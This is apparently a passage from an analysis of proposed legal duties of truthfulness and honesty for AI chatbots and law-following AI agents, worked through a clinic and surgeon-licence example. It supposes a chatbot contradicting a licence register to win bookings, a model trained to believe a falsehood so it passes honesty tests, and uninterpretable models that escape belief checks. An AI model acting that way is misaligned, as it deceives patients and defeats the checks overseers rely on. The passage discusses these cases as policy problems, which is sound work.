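A government that controls the evaluators can control what chatbots say. Evans and colleagues describe how this might happen gradually. Officials appoint sympathetic judges, who make partisan rulings about what is true. Later judges treat these rulings as precedents, or rely on AI systems that passed the early tests, so the bias can outlast the officials who introduced it.

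They reply that people would remain free to say what they like, because the duty would restrict only AI systems. That freedom protects public debate less as people get more of their information from chatbots. They also suggest having several evaluating bodies, so that nobody could easily capture them all, but admit that a determined group would then have more targets. Other options are decentralised evaluation, like Wikipedia's, or private evaluators that compete under government supervision. The open process that Wachter and colleagues want would make abuse more visible, although organised lobbies attend public consultations more reliably than patients do.

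Politicians who wanted to abuse the duty could rewrite most of these safeguards. This makes the fifth premise the weakest, and American constitutional protection for false speech reflects the same fear of political abuse. The danger is much smaller if the duty covers only facts that a reliable public record can settle, such as whether a doctor is licensed.

### A duty of honesty alone

A duty of honesty would punish a company only if its model stated something contrary to the model's beliefs. In the airborne-virus example, the enforcer would have to decide only whether the model believed its statement, not how the virus spreads. That would make it much harder for a government to impose an official view.

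The obvious difficulty is finding out what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that if researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true, its honesty is "operationally undefined". Evans and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this difficulty by building a model that nobody can interpret.

Evans and colleagues also describe a loophole that would remain even if honesty could be measured perfectly. If training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, a model can earn both rewards by coming to believe the statement. A clinic could deliberately cause this by training its chatbot on a forged register in which every rival surgeon has lost her licence. The chatbot would then be honest when it repeated the falsehood. For this reason, they would make tests of honesty only one part of certification.

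### Duties for particular fields

A legislature could instead require truthfulness only in fields where errors are dangerous and good records exist.

| Field | A record that can settle disputes | A statement the duty could cover | A question the record can't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Registers of doctors, approved drug labels | A drug's maximum daily dose | Whether an operation is worth the risk |
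| Law | Published rulings | That a ruling exists and contains the quoted words | Whether a client will win |
| Finance | Companies' official filings | Last year's reported profit | Whether the shares are a good buy |
| Voting | Election offices' notices | The date of the election | Whether a candidate's promise is realistic |

Wachter and colleagues find such duties easiest to justify for specialised systems. A chatbot that decides which patients need urgent care does a job close to a clinician's, so the company that provides it could reasonably owe some of the same duties. But many people ask general chatbots the same medical questions, and a duty limited to specialised products would not cover the answers. It would be better for the duty to depend on the question, although the company's software would sometimes fail to recognise that a question is medical.

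Wachter and colleagues suggest that several such duties might together form a general duty for models that work in many fields. This would again raise the problem of who judges contested questions, unless each duty covered only recorded facts.

### AI agents that obey the law

Newer proposals would have AI systems obey existing laws on falsehood. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI agents, which it defines as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates that paper's proposal that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the people the agents work for. The idea comes from the law of agency, under which an employee who commits fraud on her employer's orders is still responsible for it. Without that rule, employers could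 profit from the harm their agents do.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that no one should entrust AI agents with government power until the agents are verified to be law-abiding. The idea is still tentative, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it "a plausibly desirable form of AI technology".

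Requiring an AI agent to follow the law would not give it a general duty of truthfulness. Suppose the rival clinic's owner tells an agent to email an investor that the surgeon has lost her licence, and the agent can see from the register that she hasn't. A law-following agent should refuse, because sending the email would be fraud if a person did it. But the same agent could help Xavier Alvarez write a speech falsely claiming that he received the Medal of Honor, if he wanted only admiration, because American law allows that lie.

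A legal duty of truthfulness also raises the question of intent, as *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes two responses. Lawmakers could adapt legal concepts, for instance by asking what a "reasonable robot" would do, or developers could design agents to avoid anything that would be a legal wrong if a human did it.

Comparing the agent with a human is an easier place to start, but somebody still has to decide what the imagined human knows. Sending the clinic's email would be fraud by a person who had read the register, but not by one who had seen only the owner's instructions. A sensible rule would treat the agent as knowing whatever it has retrieved for the task.

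Both works also warn that obeying today's laws may not be enough, because legislators wrote them for people. A consultant who describes a treatment as favorably as possible to 20 patients a week may do little damage. An AI agent that does the same with a million patients, adapting its wording to each one, could change which treatments a whole country uses.

### The surgeon under each proposal

The proposals differ in how they treat the two chatbots from the discussion of objective standards, the one that guesses wrong about the surgeon's licence and the one that contradicts the register to win a booking.

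| Proposal | The guess | The deliberate contradiction | What the surgeon gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues' standard | Negligent falsehood | Negligent falsehood | A ruling against the company, but no automatic compensation |
| Wachter and colleagues' duty | Careless speech | Careless speech | Perhaps a more accurate chatbot later |
| Honesty only | No violation if the model has no belief about her | Violation, if somebody can prove what the model believed | Nothing for the guess |
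| Medical-information duty | Violation | Violation | Compensation, if the statute provides for it |
| Law-following agents | The agent should have checked, if the law requires care | The agent should have refused | Her existing claims, such as defamation |

Only the honesty duty treats the guess and the lie differently, but it does not punish the guess. Both violate Evans and colleagues' standard, which initially treats them alike, though they say later versions might consider whether a falsehood was motivated or random. Wachter and colleagues' duty helps the surgeon least, because it is designed for harms that no single person can sue over and leaves damaged reputations to existing law.

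A duty covering medical information, with compensation, would help her most, but a legislature would have to word it carefully. If the law required the company only to consult the register, the second chatbot's company would comply, because the chatbot consulted the register before contradicting it. The law should require the company to compare the finished answer with the register before the patient sees it.
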